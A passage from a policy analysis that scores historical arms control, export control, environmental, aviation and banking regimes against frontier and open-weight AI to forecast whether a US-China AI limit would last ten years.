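| 1 | The rule would have missed important developments within about three years | Military aviation before 1914 |

Frontier AI and open-weight AI both score 1. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind the leading ones were free to download. If that remains true, a rule that confines a dangerous ability to closed laboratories works for only about one generation of models before anyone can download something comparable. Extending the rule to developers of open-weight models would delay this, as would China's move towards closed models.

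### The distribution of gains

Even when all states want an agreement, they can fail to reach one, or resent it afterwards, because they disagree about the terms. Stephen Krasner showed this for global communications in *Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991). All countries lose if their radio stations jam one another, so almost any division of the frequencies is better than none, but each country prefers a different division. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals in which no party can gain without another losing. Krasner argued that governments were fighting over which of these deals to choose, and that power decided the result.

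States formed no regime for satellite photography of other countries' territory, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles. They did create one for radio frequencies, because no state could settle the matter alone, and its rules changed with the balance of power. This last finding is the most relevant to the ten-year outcome, because it suggests that terms accepted under one balance of power may not last when that balance shifts.

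Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting problems into those about terms and those about cheating. He argued that nearly every agreement involves both, because states must first bargain over a deal and then enforce it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the deal is easier to enforce but harder to reach.

The enforcement half follows from the collaboration game described earlier. With the same yearly payoffs and a three-year delay in detecting cheating, a state does better by complying only if the two states expect to deal with each other for more than six years.

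For the bargaining half, suppose an agreement is worth 6 a year to the state that gets its preferred terms and 4 to the other, while a year without agreement is worth 2 to each. They expect to deal with each other for *N* years. A state that holds out for one year loses 2. With probability *p* its rival gives way, and the state then gains an extra 2 in each of the remaining *N* − 1 years. If the rival doesn't give way, the state accepts the worse terms. Holding out pays if

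*p* × 2 × (*N* − 1) > 2, or *p* > 1 ÷ (*N* − 1).

For waiting to be worthwhile over three years, the state needs a better than even chance that its rival will give way, but over eleven years a chance above one in ten is enough. The longer a deal on AI seems likely to last, the more reason both governments have to wait for better terms.

Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". The United States chose to hold out even though the arms race was costly. When the two sides negotiated SALT I, signed in 1972, satellites had largely solved the monitoring problem, and the hardest questions were which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

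Fearon cautions that researchers who study negotiations miss the ones that never started because everyone expected cheating. He also had no good measure of how much leaders valued the future, so he could compare cases only roughly. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested a related idea in an experiment where players repeatedly divided resources while their bargaining strength changed. A greater chance of future rounds led to worse joint outcomes. The mechanism differs from Fearon's because the players' problem was that they could not trust promises about what a stronger rival would do later. It is arguably a closer match to AI, where the gap between the leading countries keeps changing.

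Most of this bears on reaching an agreement, which the ten-year forecast takes as given. It may even imply that a long and bitter negotiation is a mildly good sign, because states have little reason to bargain hard over terms they do not expect to keep. But high stakes remain dangerous after an agreement is reached. Fearon points out that retaliation may no longer work if the agreement has shifted the balance of power, so a state that falls behind under an AI limit could not rely on threats of retaliation for protection.

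### American and Chinese positions in 2026

The United States and China have found it easier to quantify their agreements on trade than on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that their talks in Shenzhen covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions. They also agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, and the two presidents discussed superintelligence without going into what it means.

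The most direct argument against an early limit is McGuire's claim that China will not accept or keep a meaningful one while it believes it can catch up. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, before the 2026 Beijing summit, that China was eight months behind the United States. He recommends tighter export controls to widen the lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then want restraints on American AI badly enough to accept restraints of its own, and would comply because it feared detection and reprisal by a much stronger rival.

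Mahmood, who describes similar thinking among American policymakers, writes that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either when the two sides were at overall parity or after one side decided that it could not win the competition. This claim does not cover agreements among many states, in which weaker parties have accepted unequal terms, as Japan did on battleships in 1922 and most countries did under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

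Critics make two replies. AI Frontiers contends that export controls have only delayed China in catching up, partly because scarcity pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. If so, the wide lead that McGuire's plan depends on may never come, or may not last. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the two governments can take practical steps before the conditions for a full agreement exist, for example by extending their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse.

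McGuire's argument also has a gap on the American side. If a country that expects to catch up won't accept limits, a country with a two-year lead has little reason to accept them either. Dulles reasoned this way, and 17 years passed between his memo and SALT I. Public positions in 2026 fit this better than they fit McGuire's account. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's statement may not show that he would accept limits, though. Fearon notes that Dulles used arms control talks mainly to win over public opinion.

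A limit signed when the American lead was at its widest could also be fragile, because its terms would reflect that lead and China would have grounds to reopen them as the gap closed. McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists already describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Watts found many attempts to use law to protect such advantages, including British efforts to ban the submarine, but few succeeded.

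| Score | Observable test | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The principal states expect similar gains, or none of them minds if another gains more | Air traffic rules |
| 0.5 | The terms would clearly favour some principal states, but the dispute is mainly about money or convenience, so payments or exemptions could settle it | Radio frequencies |
| 1 | The principal states are rivals, the terms would affect which of them is ahead, and at least one treats staying ahead or catching up as a matter of security | Limits on long-range missiles |

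Frontier AI scores 1 because both governments treat their relative position as a matter of security. Open-weight AI scores 0.5. A ban on releasing such models would probably hurt China more, since, as Tech Policy Press notes, its AI companies have typically let anyone download their models. But the other country can use a released model too, so neither can gain much of a lasting lead from it.

### AI's full set of scores

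| Feature | Frontier AI | Open-weight AI | Most defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | 1 | 1 | None |
| Verifiability | 0.5 | 1 | Frontier AI at 1 |
| Private firms | 0.5 | 1 | Frontier AI at 1 |
| Pace of change | 1 | 1 | Open-weight AI at 0.5, if the most capable models stay closed |
| Distributional stakes | 1 | 0.5 | Open-weight AI at 1, if governments come to see releases as a threat |

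Frontier and open-weight AI differ by 1.5 on these scores, so the same precedent can match one well and the other poorly. A forecaster should decide which kind of AI a limit would cover before looking for precedents, and should not average the two columns.

Pace also overlaps with verifiability. Falling computing needs make a threshold obsolete and allow dangerous work to move to smaller sites that satellites miss. Frontier AI's verifiability score of 0.5 is based on what outsiders can see today, which keeps the two features mostly separate. A forecaster who raised that score to 1 because data centres will become easier to hide would count the same trend twice.

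## Scoring the arms control and export control regimes

Five of the ten older regimes aim to cap a weapon, ban one, or stop a technology from spreading. They are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on missiles and missile defences, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the export controls on encryption that the United States led in the 1990s. Their scores come from the same tests as AI's, and several could reasonably be half a point higher or lower.

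### The problem as it stood at the time

A regime's scores should describe the problem as it stood when governments created the regime. For example, nuclear technology today looks unlike AI partly because only a few actors, all of them states, have the weapons. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled them. But President John F. Kennedy had predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and President Lyndon Johnson warned that by 1985 the world's power stations would probably produce enough plutonium for tens of bombs every day.

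When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, nobody knew that the number of nuclear powers would stay small, and the treaty is probably part of the reason it did. A forecaster who scored that small number as a feature of the problem would rate the treaty a worse precedent for AI partly because it worked. State ownership belongs in the scores because it came before the treaty. Congress placed all fissionable material in the United States under a government commission in 1946.

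The rule also excludes secrets that came out later. Forecasters cannot see what governments are hiding about AI today, so a fair comparison uses what a well-informed observer could have known when the older arrangement began. A forecaster should still use everything historians have since learned when judging outcomes.

### The case studies

Wasil and colleagues provide many of the facts. For each of five arrangements, they asked what it was for, what powers it had, who governed it, and whether any state had failed to comply.

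| Arrangement | Means of checking | Who decides | Non-compliance described |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites and can report breaches to the UN Security Council | A 35-member board, with 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology | Iran's secret programme, which an opposition group revealed in 2002 |
| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear forces | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | A two-country commission, by consensus | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
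| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Routine inspections, and short-notice ones that a member cannot refuse | A 41-member council, usually by a two-thirds majority | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections; states report on themselves | Members, at conferences every five years | The Soviet weapons programme |
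| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | No inspections; members share information about sales | All members, by consensus | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |

Wasil and colleagues wanted lessons for designing AI agreements, and did not score the arrangements for their likeness to AI or weight them. They also looked for a case of non-compliance in every arrangement, so their list does not show how common non-compliance is. Their main lesson is that strong inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical regimes and that the lack of them undermined the biological one. That may be right, but the nuclear and chemical inspectors may also have had easier problems to deal with. The second and third columns concern treaty design, so the scores below do not use them.

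### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Dual use scores 0.5 because peaceful and military nuclear work were hard to tell apart, but few industries used the technology. Goldschmidt, who chaired the IAEA's board of governors, recounts in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the two superpowers agreed from late 1966 that even a "peaceful" nuclear explosion was technically indistinguishable from a weapon.

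The score for verifiability is also 0.5, though some governments at the time would have argued for 1. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would carry out industrial espionage. To reassure them, the United States and Britain offered in 1967 to open their own civil plants to inspection, while the Soviet Union refused. Goldschmidt thought the offer was mostly psychological, because the two countries would choose which plants to show. A score of 0.5 still seems right because inspectors could detect a serious diversion mainly by accounting for uranium and plutonium, without learning every detail of how a plant worked.

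Private firms score 0 because governments controlled most of the sensitive work. One could argue for 0.5, because the commercial worries of the West German and Japanese reactor industries shaped the negotiations.

Pace also scores 0. A rule written in 1958 about enriched uranium and plutonium would still have covered almost every route to a bomb ten years later. A rule that listed enrichment plants by method would soon have needed an entry for centrifuges. On the day the treaty took effect, West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands agreed to develop them together.

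Distributional stakes score 1. The treaty divided the world permanently into five nuclear powers and everyone else, and Goldschmidt judged that the five made no real concessions. Some of the resulting disputes were about money. West Germany, Italy and Japan wanted and got a guarantee that they could compete freely in civil nuclear power. India objected on security grounds. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no alternative to keeping a nuclear option open with China and Pakistan as neighbours, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

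The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, and its member states were still keeping to its central limit ten years later. Goldschmidt reports that 111 countries had signed by the end of 1979 and that those with nuclear facilities had put those facilities under IAEA safeguards. West Germany, Italy and Japan did not ratify until 1975 and 1976, and he thought the treaty would have lost all its political value without them.

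India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, but it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty still counts as kept. Some forecasters may find that too generous. An AI limit between the United States and China could likewise pass the ten-year test even if a third country built what the two had given up.

North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In May 2026, the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

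### The US-Soviet limits of 1972

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles and had no end date. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles and capped the number on submarines.

Dual use and private firms both score 0, because these weapons looked distinctive and belonged to governments. Verifiability also scores 0, because satellites could count missile silos. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the negotiators looked for limits each side could check without entering the other's territory.

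That last score depends on what the negotiators chose to limit. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so a cap on warheads would have scored at least 0.5. The United States wanted to ban mobile launchers because they were also hard to count, but the Soviet Union refused and the Interim Agreement did not cover them.

Pace scores 0.5. A cap on launchers written in 1962 would still have applied to the right silos in 1972, but it would not have covered a large change in what the missiles could do, as the United States was fitting single missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The rule would also have needed an entry for missile defences, which the Soviet Union had begun to deploy around Moscow by 1966. The pace score excludes the roughly 200 land-based missiles a year that the Soviet Union was adding during the talks, because building more of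 the same weapon does not make a technical rule obsolete.

The two sides were plainly competing for advantage, so distributional stakes score 1. The freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with 1,618, while the Americans led in warheads and long-range bombers. Congress asked the president to ensure that no future treaty left the United States with lower limits on its intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), President Ronald Reagan still complained about "the inequities of the SALT I agreement".

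The ten-year outcome is harder to settle because the two agreements, which both took effect in October 1972, fared differently. The ABM Treaty was still in force ten years later, but the Interim Agreement had expired in 1977, although both governments had promised to go on observing it. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Reagan said in May 1982 that he would not undercut the limits while the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He ended that policy only in May 1986. The two states therefore respected the freeze for longer than many formal treaties last, but the Interim Agreement on its own fails the ten-year test.

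The pair counts as kept because the missile-defence limit was the more permanent part. FAS describes the Interim Agreement as essentially a holding action to complement that limit. One Soviet breach is serious evidence against this score. By 1982 the Soviet Union had started building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one, and it admitted the breach in 1989. The radar did not amount to a forbidden national defence, so the central limit arguably held. A forecaster who expects an AI limit to resemble a numerical cap should also run the forecast with this outcome set to 0.

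The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with no binding successor (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons work was the example of the hardest case on both the dual-use and verifiability scales, so the Biological Weapons Convention scores 1 on each. Britain's draft treaty included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when negotiating the final text, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Thirty years later, when the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, its ambassador argued that a country violating the treaty could still hide "significant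 efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities".

Private firms score 0, because governments ran the weapons programmes. This is one of the harder scores to defend, because drug companies and universities in the West also had the skills and equipment to make weapons. A forecaster who counts everyone with that capability as part of the problem could justify a 1.

The convention's score for pace depends on the date of scoring. A list of dangerous agents written in 1962 would have needed a few additions by 1972, such as the Marburg virus, which scientists identified in 1967, so the convention gets a 0.5. Soon afterwards, genetic engineering transformed the field, and the Soviet Union built its expanded programme around the new methods, as Zilinskas (2016) describes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Scored on these later developments, the convention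 would get a 1 and look more like AI. But forecasters do not know what AI's next decade will bring, so the older case should not be scored with hindsight.

The same reasoning applies to distributional stakes, which also score 0.5. The parties were military rivals, but the convention put the same ban on all of them, and the United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969 after a review found that they offered no compelling military advantage. Soviet leaders evidently disagreed, because at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention, they approved a huge expansion of their programme. The stakes would have scored 1 if Western negotiators had known about that decision.

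The convention's outcome is clearly broken, because the Soviet Union was violating it from the time it took effect in March 1975. Wasil and colleagues report that Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of the Soviet programme, employed more than 50,000 people. They produced large quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for delivery by long-range missile. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover, as well as five military sites.

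Other governments learned the full extent of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Anyone compiling a base rate from the public record in 1985 might easily have counted the convention as a success. Hard-to-verify regimes are therefore more likely to have undiscovered failures than undiscovered successes, particularly when the ten-year date is recent.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

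The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Chemical technology, like biotechnology, scores 1 on dual use.

Verifiability scores 0.5. Large chemical plants are easy to find, and an inspector can often detect a forbidden agent by taking samples, which reveals less than a full account of the manufacturing process would. Small-scale production is much harder to catch. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent it had made itself, in the Tokyo subway. The score of 0.5 assumes the parties mainly feared arsenals large enough for a war. A forecaster who considers a few kilograms a serious breach should score verifiability at 1.

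The Chemical Weapons Convention scores 0.5 on private firms. Governments owned the weapons, but foreign companies had helped Iraq equip its chemical weapons programme in the 1980s, so an effective ban had to cover private suppliers. The main American chemical industry association supported the convention. The chemical industry is therefore a closer match for frontier AI developers than the state laboratories behind most nuclear weapons are.

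Pace scores 0.5 because chemists had developed new chemical weapons agents over the years, but the basic production methods were old. Distributional stakes also score 0.5. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks, no longer expected chemical weapons to decide which of them was ahead, and the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement in 1990 to stop making them. Much of the remaining disagreement among the wider membership was about trade in chemicals, and exemptions and assistance could partly settle it.

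The limit held, judging by the evidence from April 2007. The ban was in force by then, and neither of the two main possessors was known to be making new weapons. Both had missed the convention's original deadline for destroying their stocks, which fell that month, but they were using extensions that the convention allowed and the other members had approved.

This outcome is less certain than the others. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the British government accused Russia of running a secret programme that began in the 2000s and later produced small quantities of such agents. Russia denied it. If Russia was already breaking the ban in 2007, the outcome should arguably change to "broken", although nobody has alleged a programme as large as the Soviet biological weapons programme. "Kept" is the better estimate for now, but a forecaster should check how much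 their forecast depends on it.

Wasil and colleagues note that Syria lost its voting and other rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2021, and that the United States has accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the late 1970s the United States classified encryption products as munitions and limited their export, because officials wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreign governments and others whose messages they hoped to intercept. Companies generally could not export products above a certain strength unless the authorities had a way to obtain the key.

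This is the least treaty-like of the five cases. The United States led the policy and other supplier countries coordinated parts of it, first through a Cold War export control committee and from 1996 through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The foreign buyers had not agreed to any of these controls. The case is better evidence about whether governments can contain software that companies want to sell than about whether rivals keep promises to each other.

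By the mid-1990s encryption easily met both conditions for a 1 on dual use. The same methods could protect an army's orders or a bank transfer, and Vermeer notes that finance, health care and online shopping came to depend on them. Encryption also scores 1 on verifiability. Anyone could copy encryption software and send it abroad without using a port or a factory, and foreign programmers could write their own from published research.

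Private firms score 1 because the controls cost American software companies sales. Vermeer reports some evidence that they lost market share to competitors in countries with looser rules.

Pace scores 0.5, though this is a closer call. In 1995 a researcher in France used spare computers to break a message encrypted at the 40-bit strength that American companies could readily export, in about a week. Thresholds based on key length needed to rise as computers improved, but experts could foresee that, and the underlying mathematics changed slowly. Someone who put more emphasis on the sudden growth of the web could reasonably choose 1.

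Distributional stakes score 0.5. The controls served American intelligence agencies more than they served other suppliers, but the supplier countries were mostly allies, and their disputes were largely about markets.

The most sensible starting date is 1996, when the Wassenaar Arrangement set up the multilateral version of the controls that existed when encryption became a mass-market product. The central limit was gone by 2006, because around 2000 the United States began to let companies export most commercial encryption of any strength after a government review. Starting in the late 1970s would change the score to a success, since the munitions controls were still in force ten years later. But few private users wanted encryption in those years, so that period is a poor guide to a technology already in commercial use.

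The encryption controls failed because they lost support and legal force within the United States, not because rivals cheated. In 1979 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had built some agreement with academics about why controls were necessary. According to Vermeer, that agreement faded as commercial demand grew and companies felt shut out of decisions. In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. Court cases on free speech and new legislation then weakened the government's power to enforce the rules. Vermeer thinks that the controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but that determined users obtained it anyway.

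### Which regimes are nearest to AI

| | Dual use | Verifiability | Private firms | Pace | Distributional stakes | Ten-year outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Kept |
| US-Soviet limits of 1972 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Kept |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Broken |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Kept |
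| Encryption export controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Broken |
| Frontier AI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Open-weight AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | – |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closest to frontier AI. The two have the same scores on dual use, verifiability and private firms, and differ by 0.5 on each of pace and distributional stakes, so the distance between them is 1. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the encryption controls are at a distance of 2, and the 1972 limits are at 2.5.

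Both of the convention's differences from frontier AI made its problem easier. Chemistry was changing more slowly than AI, and neither Washington nor Moscow thought nerve gas would decide which of them led the world. A forecaster who relied on this precedent alone would probably be too hopeful. The two nuclear regimes match frontier AI on distributional stakes, so they provide evidence about rivalry that the chemical case lacks.

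Vermeer instead suggested that the nuclear model may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. He did not include chemical weapons among the four technologies he compared. The nuclear treaty scores lower on the five features mainly because nuclear technology changed slowly and belonged to governments. Vermeer made a similar point about ownership, noting that commercial uses have driven AI, while military uses dominated the debate about nuclear governance.

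None of the five regimes scores 1 on pace. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the speed of AI a real but often overstated obstacle to agreement, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. If so, a limit on military uses of AI might deserve a 0.5. The argument doesn't apply to a cap on training, which developers could outgrow whether or not any army had adopted their latest model.

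The convention's lead also depends on AI's verifiability score, which is doubtful. If frontier AI scored 1 on verifiability, the chemical, biological and encryption cases would all be at a distance of 1.5 from it. States kept only one of those three arrangements, so the history a forecaster should consult depends partly on whether inspectors can check a data centre without learning its secrets.

For open-weight AI, the nearest case is encryption, at a distance of 0.5. It matches on every feature except pace, and in both cases governments want to contain a file that anyone can copy. The biological and chemical conventions come next at 1.5, followed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty at 3.5 and the 1972 limits at 4. If the Biological Weapons Convention scored 1 on private firms, it would tie with encryption. That would barely change a forecast, since neither regime lasted ten years intact, but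 it would change the kind of failure to watch for. Encryption controls ended because the country that led them no longer wanted to enforce them, whereas the biological ban failed because one of its principal members cheated from the first day.

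## Scoring the environmental, safety and financial regimes

In most of the security regimes, governments limited their own weapons, while limits in fields such as refrigeration, energy and banking fell mainly on companies, as a limit on AI would. The five civilian cases are the Montreal Protocol on ozone, the Kyoto Protocol on climate, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the 1988 Basel accord on bank capital, and the guidelines on recombinant DNA that followed a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Only ozone and climate appear in the two databases that Breitmeier and colleagues analysed, so the statistical evidence on problem structure is little help with the other three.

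### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by about the end of the 1990s. Manufacturers used these chemicals to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and make foam.

Private firms score 0.5, but two years earlier they would have scored 1. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, spent the 1970s arguing against regulation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that Americans stopped buying CFC aerosols and their government banned most of them, which left producers with spare capacity and flat prices for more than a decade. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, DuPont expected strict rules at home, and in September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit.

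DuPont also stood to gain from the limit. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and customers would not pay that while they could still buy the originals, so only a worldwide limit could create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe describe this sort of alliance with environmentalists as one of "the green and the greedy". European producers were slower to see the benefit. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that the European Community suspected American firms had already developed substitutes in secret.

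Chemical companies had promising substitutes for CFCs but no finished products. In March 1988, company officials said alternatives for key uses were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The limit on CFCs seems to have sped up development. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how producers pooled their safety testing while competing to reach the market first. By 1989 DuPont was promising commercial production of one leading replacement by the end of 1990, about three years earlier than observers had expected. Falkner argues that governments' later decisions to tighten the protocol depended heavily on what these companies showed they could make.

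Frontier AI also scores 0.5 on private firms, but the score overstates the similarity. An AI developer under a cap on training has no obvious replacement to sell at five times the price, so it would lack DuPont's reason to want the cap tightened.

The other scores are less contentious:

- Dual use scores 0. Armed forces used some of the chemicals, but for cooling and putting out fires rather than as weapons.
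- Verifiability scores 0.5. The plants were large and few, and air samples showed how much had escaped worldwide, but attributing it to a country required production records.
- Pace scores 0, because the main CFCs had been on sale for decades. A rule written in 1977 might have needed an entry for halons, the fire-fighting chemicals that the protocol also covered, so 0.5 is possible.
- Distributional stakes score 0.5. Britain wanted to protect its CFC exports, and China and India objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. Money and exemptions settled much of this. Sunstein reports that developing countries got a ten-year delay and a fund that began at $400 million.

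The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989 and counts as a kept agreement. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely, which went beyond the original cuts. Atmospheric concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals began falling in 1994. Russia missed a 1996 deadline for ending production, but that deadline came from the later, stricter rules.

Sunstein attributes this success mainly to how much the United States stood to gain, which none of the five features records. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. Had the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion. A country in that position has no reason to cheat, whatever the others do. The US and Chinese governments do not appear to think they would gain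 from capping their own AI regardless of what the other does.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries for the years 2008 to 2012. It scores the same as the ozone treaty on four of the five features, but scores 1 on private firms. American companies fought the caps, and the emitters ranged from power stations to farms and family cars.

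The scores for dual use and pace are both 0. Carbon dioxide is a waste product, so states had no military version to look for. (A literal reader could score dual use at 1, since tanks burn much the same fuel as lorries.) Pace scores 0 because the main gases were the same in 1997 as in 1987. The developing countries' share of emissions did grow, and *Regime Effectiveness* (2015) holds that this made the protocol's narrow list of capped countries increasingly obsolete. The pace score leaves out this shift, as it left out the Soviet Union's new missiles.

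Verifiability scores 0.5 because outsiders could estimate emissions from fuel statistics but needed a country's own records for farms and forests.

Distributional stakes score 0.5, though 1 is arguable. One influential estimate that Sunstein cites put the likely cost to the United States at $325 billion and the net cost to the whole world at $217 billion, which was lower because Russia and eastern Europe would earn money by selling spare emission permits. Bush (2001), in *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*, objected that the treaty exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The score would be 1 if he had described the exemption as a threat to national security, but his complaint was about money and fairness.

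The ten-year outcome is the hardest of the five to score. Kyoto took effect in February 2005 without the United States, which had signed in 1998 but never ratified. Its absence badly weakened the treaty but does not count as a breach, just as India's bomb did not count against the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Canada's withdrawal is different because Canada had accepted a cap. The policy institute IISD (2011) reported that Canada's environment minister announced the withdrawal in December 2011, arguing that a treaty that committed neither the United States nor China to cuts would not work. A notice from the United Nations (2011) gave the withdrawal date as 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period covered by Canada's cap ended.

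Everyone else complied, at least on paper, although Sunstein had predicted in 2007 that non-compliance would be widespread. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used the final figures and found that only nine of the 36 countries that fully took part had emitted more than their caps allowed, and that all nine made up the difference with credits and permits. As a group, the countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", meaning allowances for emissions that had already disappeared, mostly when industry collapsed in the former Soviet bloc. Generous accounting for forests and land use added another 0.4 billion. Without the hot air and the land-use accounting, the group would have fallen slightly short on these figures. This is close to what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect of a shallow obligation.

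Kyoto counts as broken because its caps expired at the end of 2012 and the amendment that set a second round had not taken effect by February 2015. Japan and Russia had declined to accept new targets in any case. A forecaster who only wants to know whether states honour the caps they accept should change this outcome to "kept" and see how much the forecast changes.

Ozone depletion and climate change differ by only half a point on one feature but had opposite outcomes, which casts some doubt on the method. Sunstein's explanation is that, by the estimates officials took seriously, the ozone treaty was a good deal for the United States and Kyoto was a bad one. *Regime Effectiveness* likewise attributes the climate regime's poor results mainly to a very malign problem. The cost of compliance for the principal states therefore needs a separate check, as scientific uncertainty does.

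### The Chicago Convention

Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944. Its central restriction bars airlines from flying scheduled services into another member's airspace without that member's permission. Members also follow common standards in areas such as pilots' licences and the airworthiness of aircraft.

Airlines had strong reasons to want common rules. A carrier that serves ten countries cannot retrain its pilots and refit its aircraft for each country, and a carrier that ignores the rules may have nowhere to land. The problem is close to a pure coordination game. The regime scores 0.5 for private firms because the large American airlines were private and stood to gain, but governments owned or would soon own many of the European ones.

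Distributional stakes score 0 only because the negotiators set aside the hardest question, which was how to allocate traffic on international routes. The United States expected to have most of the world's airliners after the war and wanted open competition, while Britain wanted governments to share out the traffic. They could not agree, and pairs of governments later settled most routes and fares between themselves. A convention that divided up the traffic would have scored 0.5.

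Verifiability also scores 0, because an aircraft that breaks the rule has to appear in the airspace of the state that wants to enforce it. Dual use scores 0.5 because bombers and fighters were easy to recognise by 1944, but aviation was in very wide use and the same transport planes carried soldiers and passengers. Pace also scores 0.5. A safety rule from 1934 would have needed new figures for the larger, faster airliners that followed, a change engineers could foresee. Jet engines might justify a 1, but no airline was flying jets yet.

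The convention took effect in April 1947, and ten years later its members were keeping to the central limit. It also forbids military aircraft to cross another state's territory without permission. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union, which had not joined the convention, without permission. Civil flights continued under the same rules. The convention seems to have survived the Cold War partly because it restricted the rivals' armed forces so little, so its success is weak evidence about a limit that would restrain them.

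### The Basel accord

Banks fund their loans partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors do. In 1988 the Group of Ten, a club of leading industrial economies, agreed that their international banks must hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

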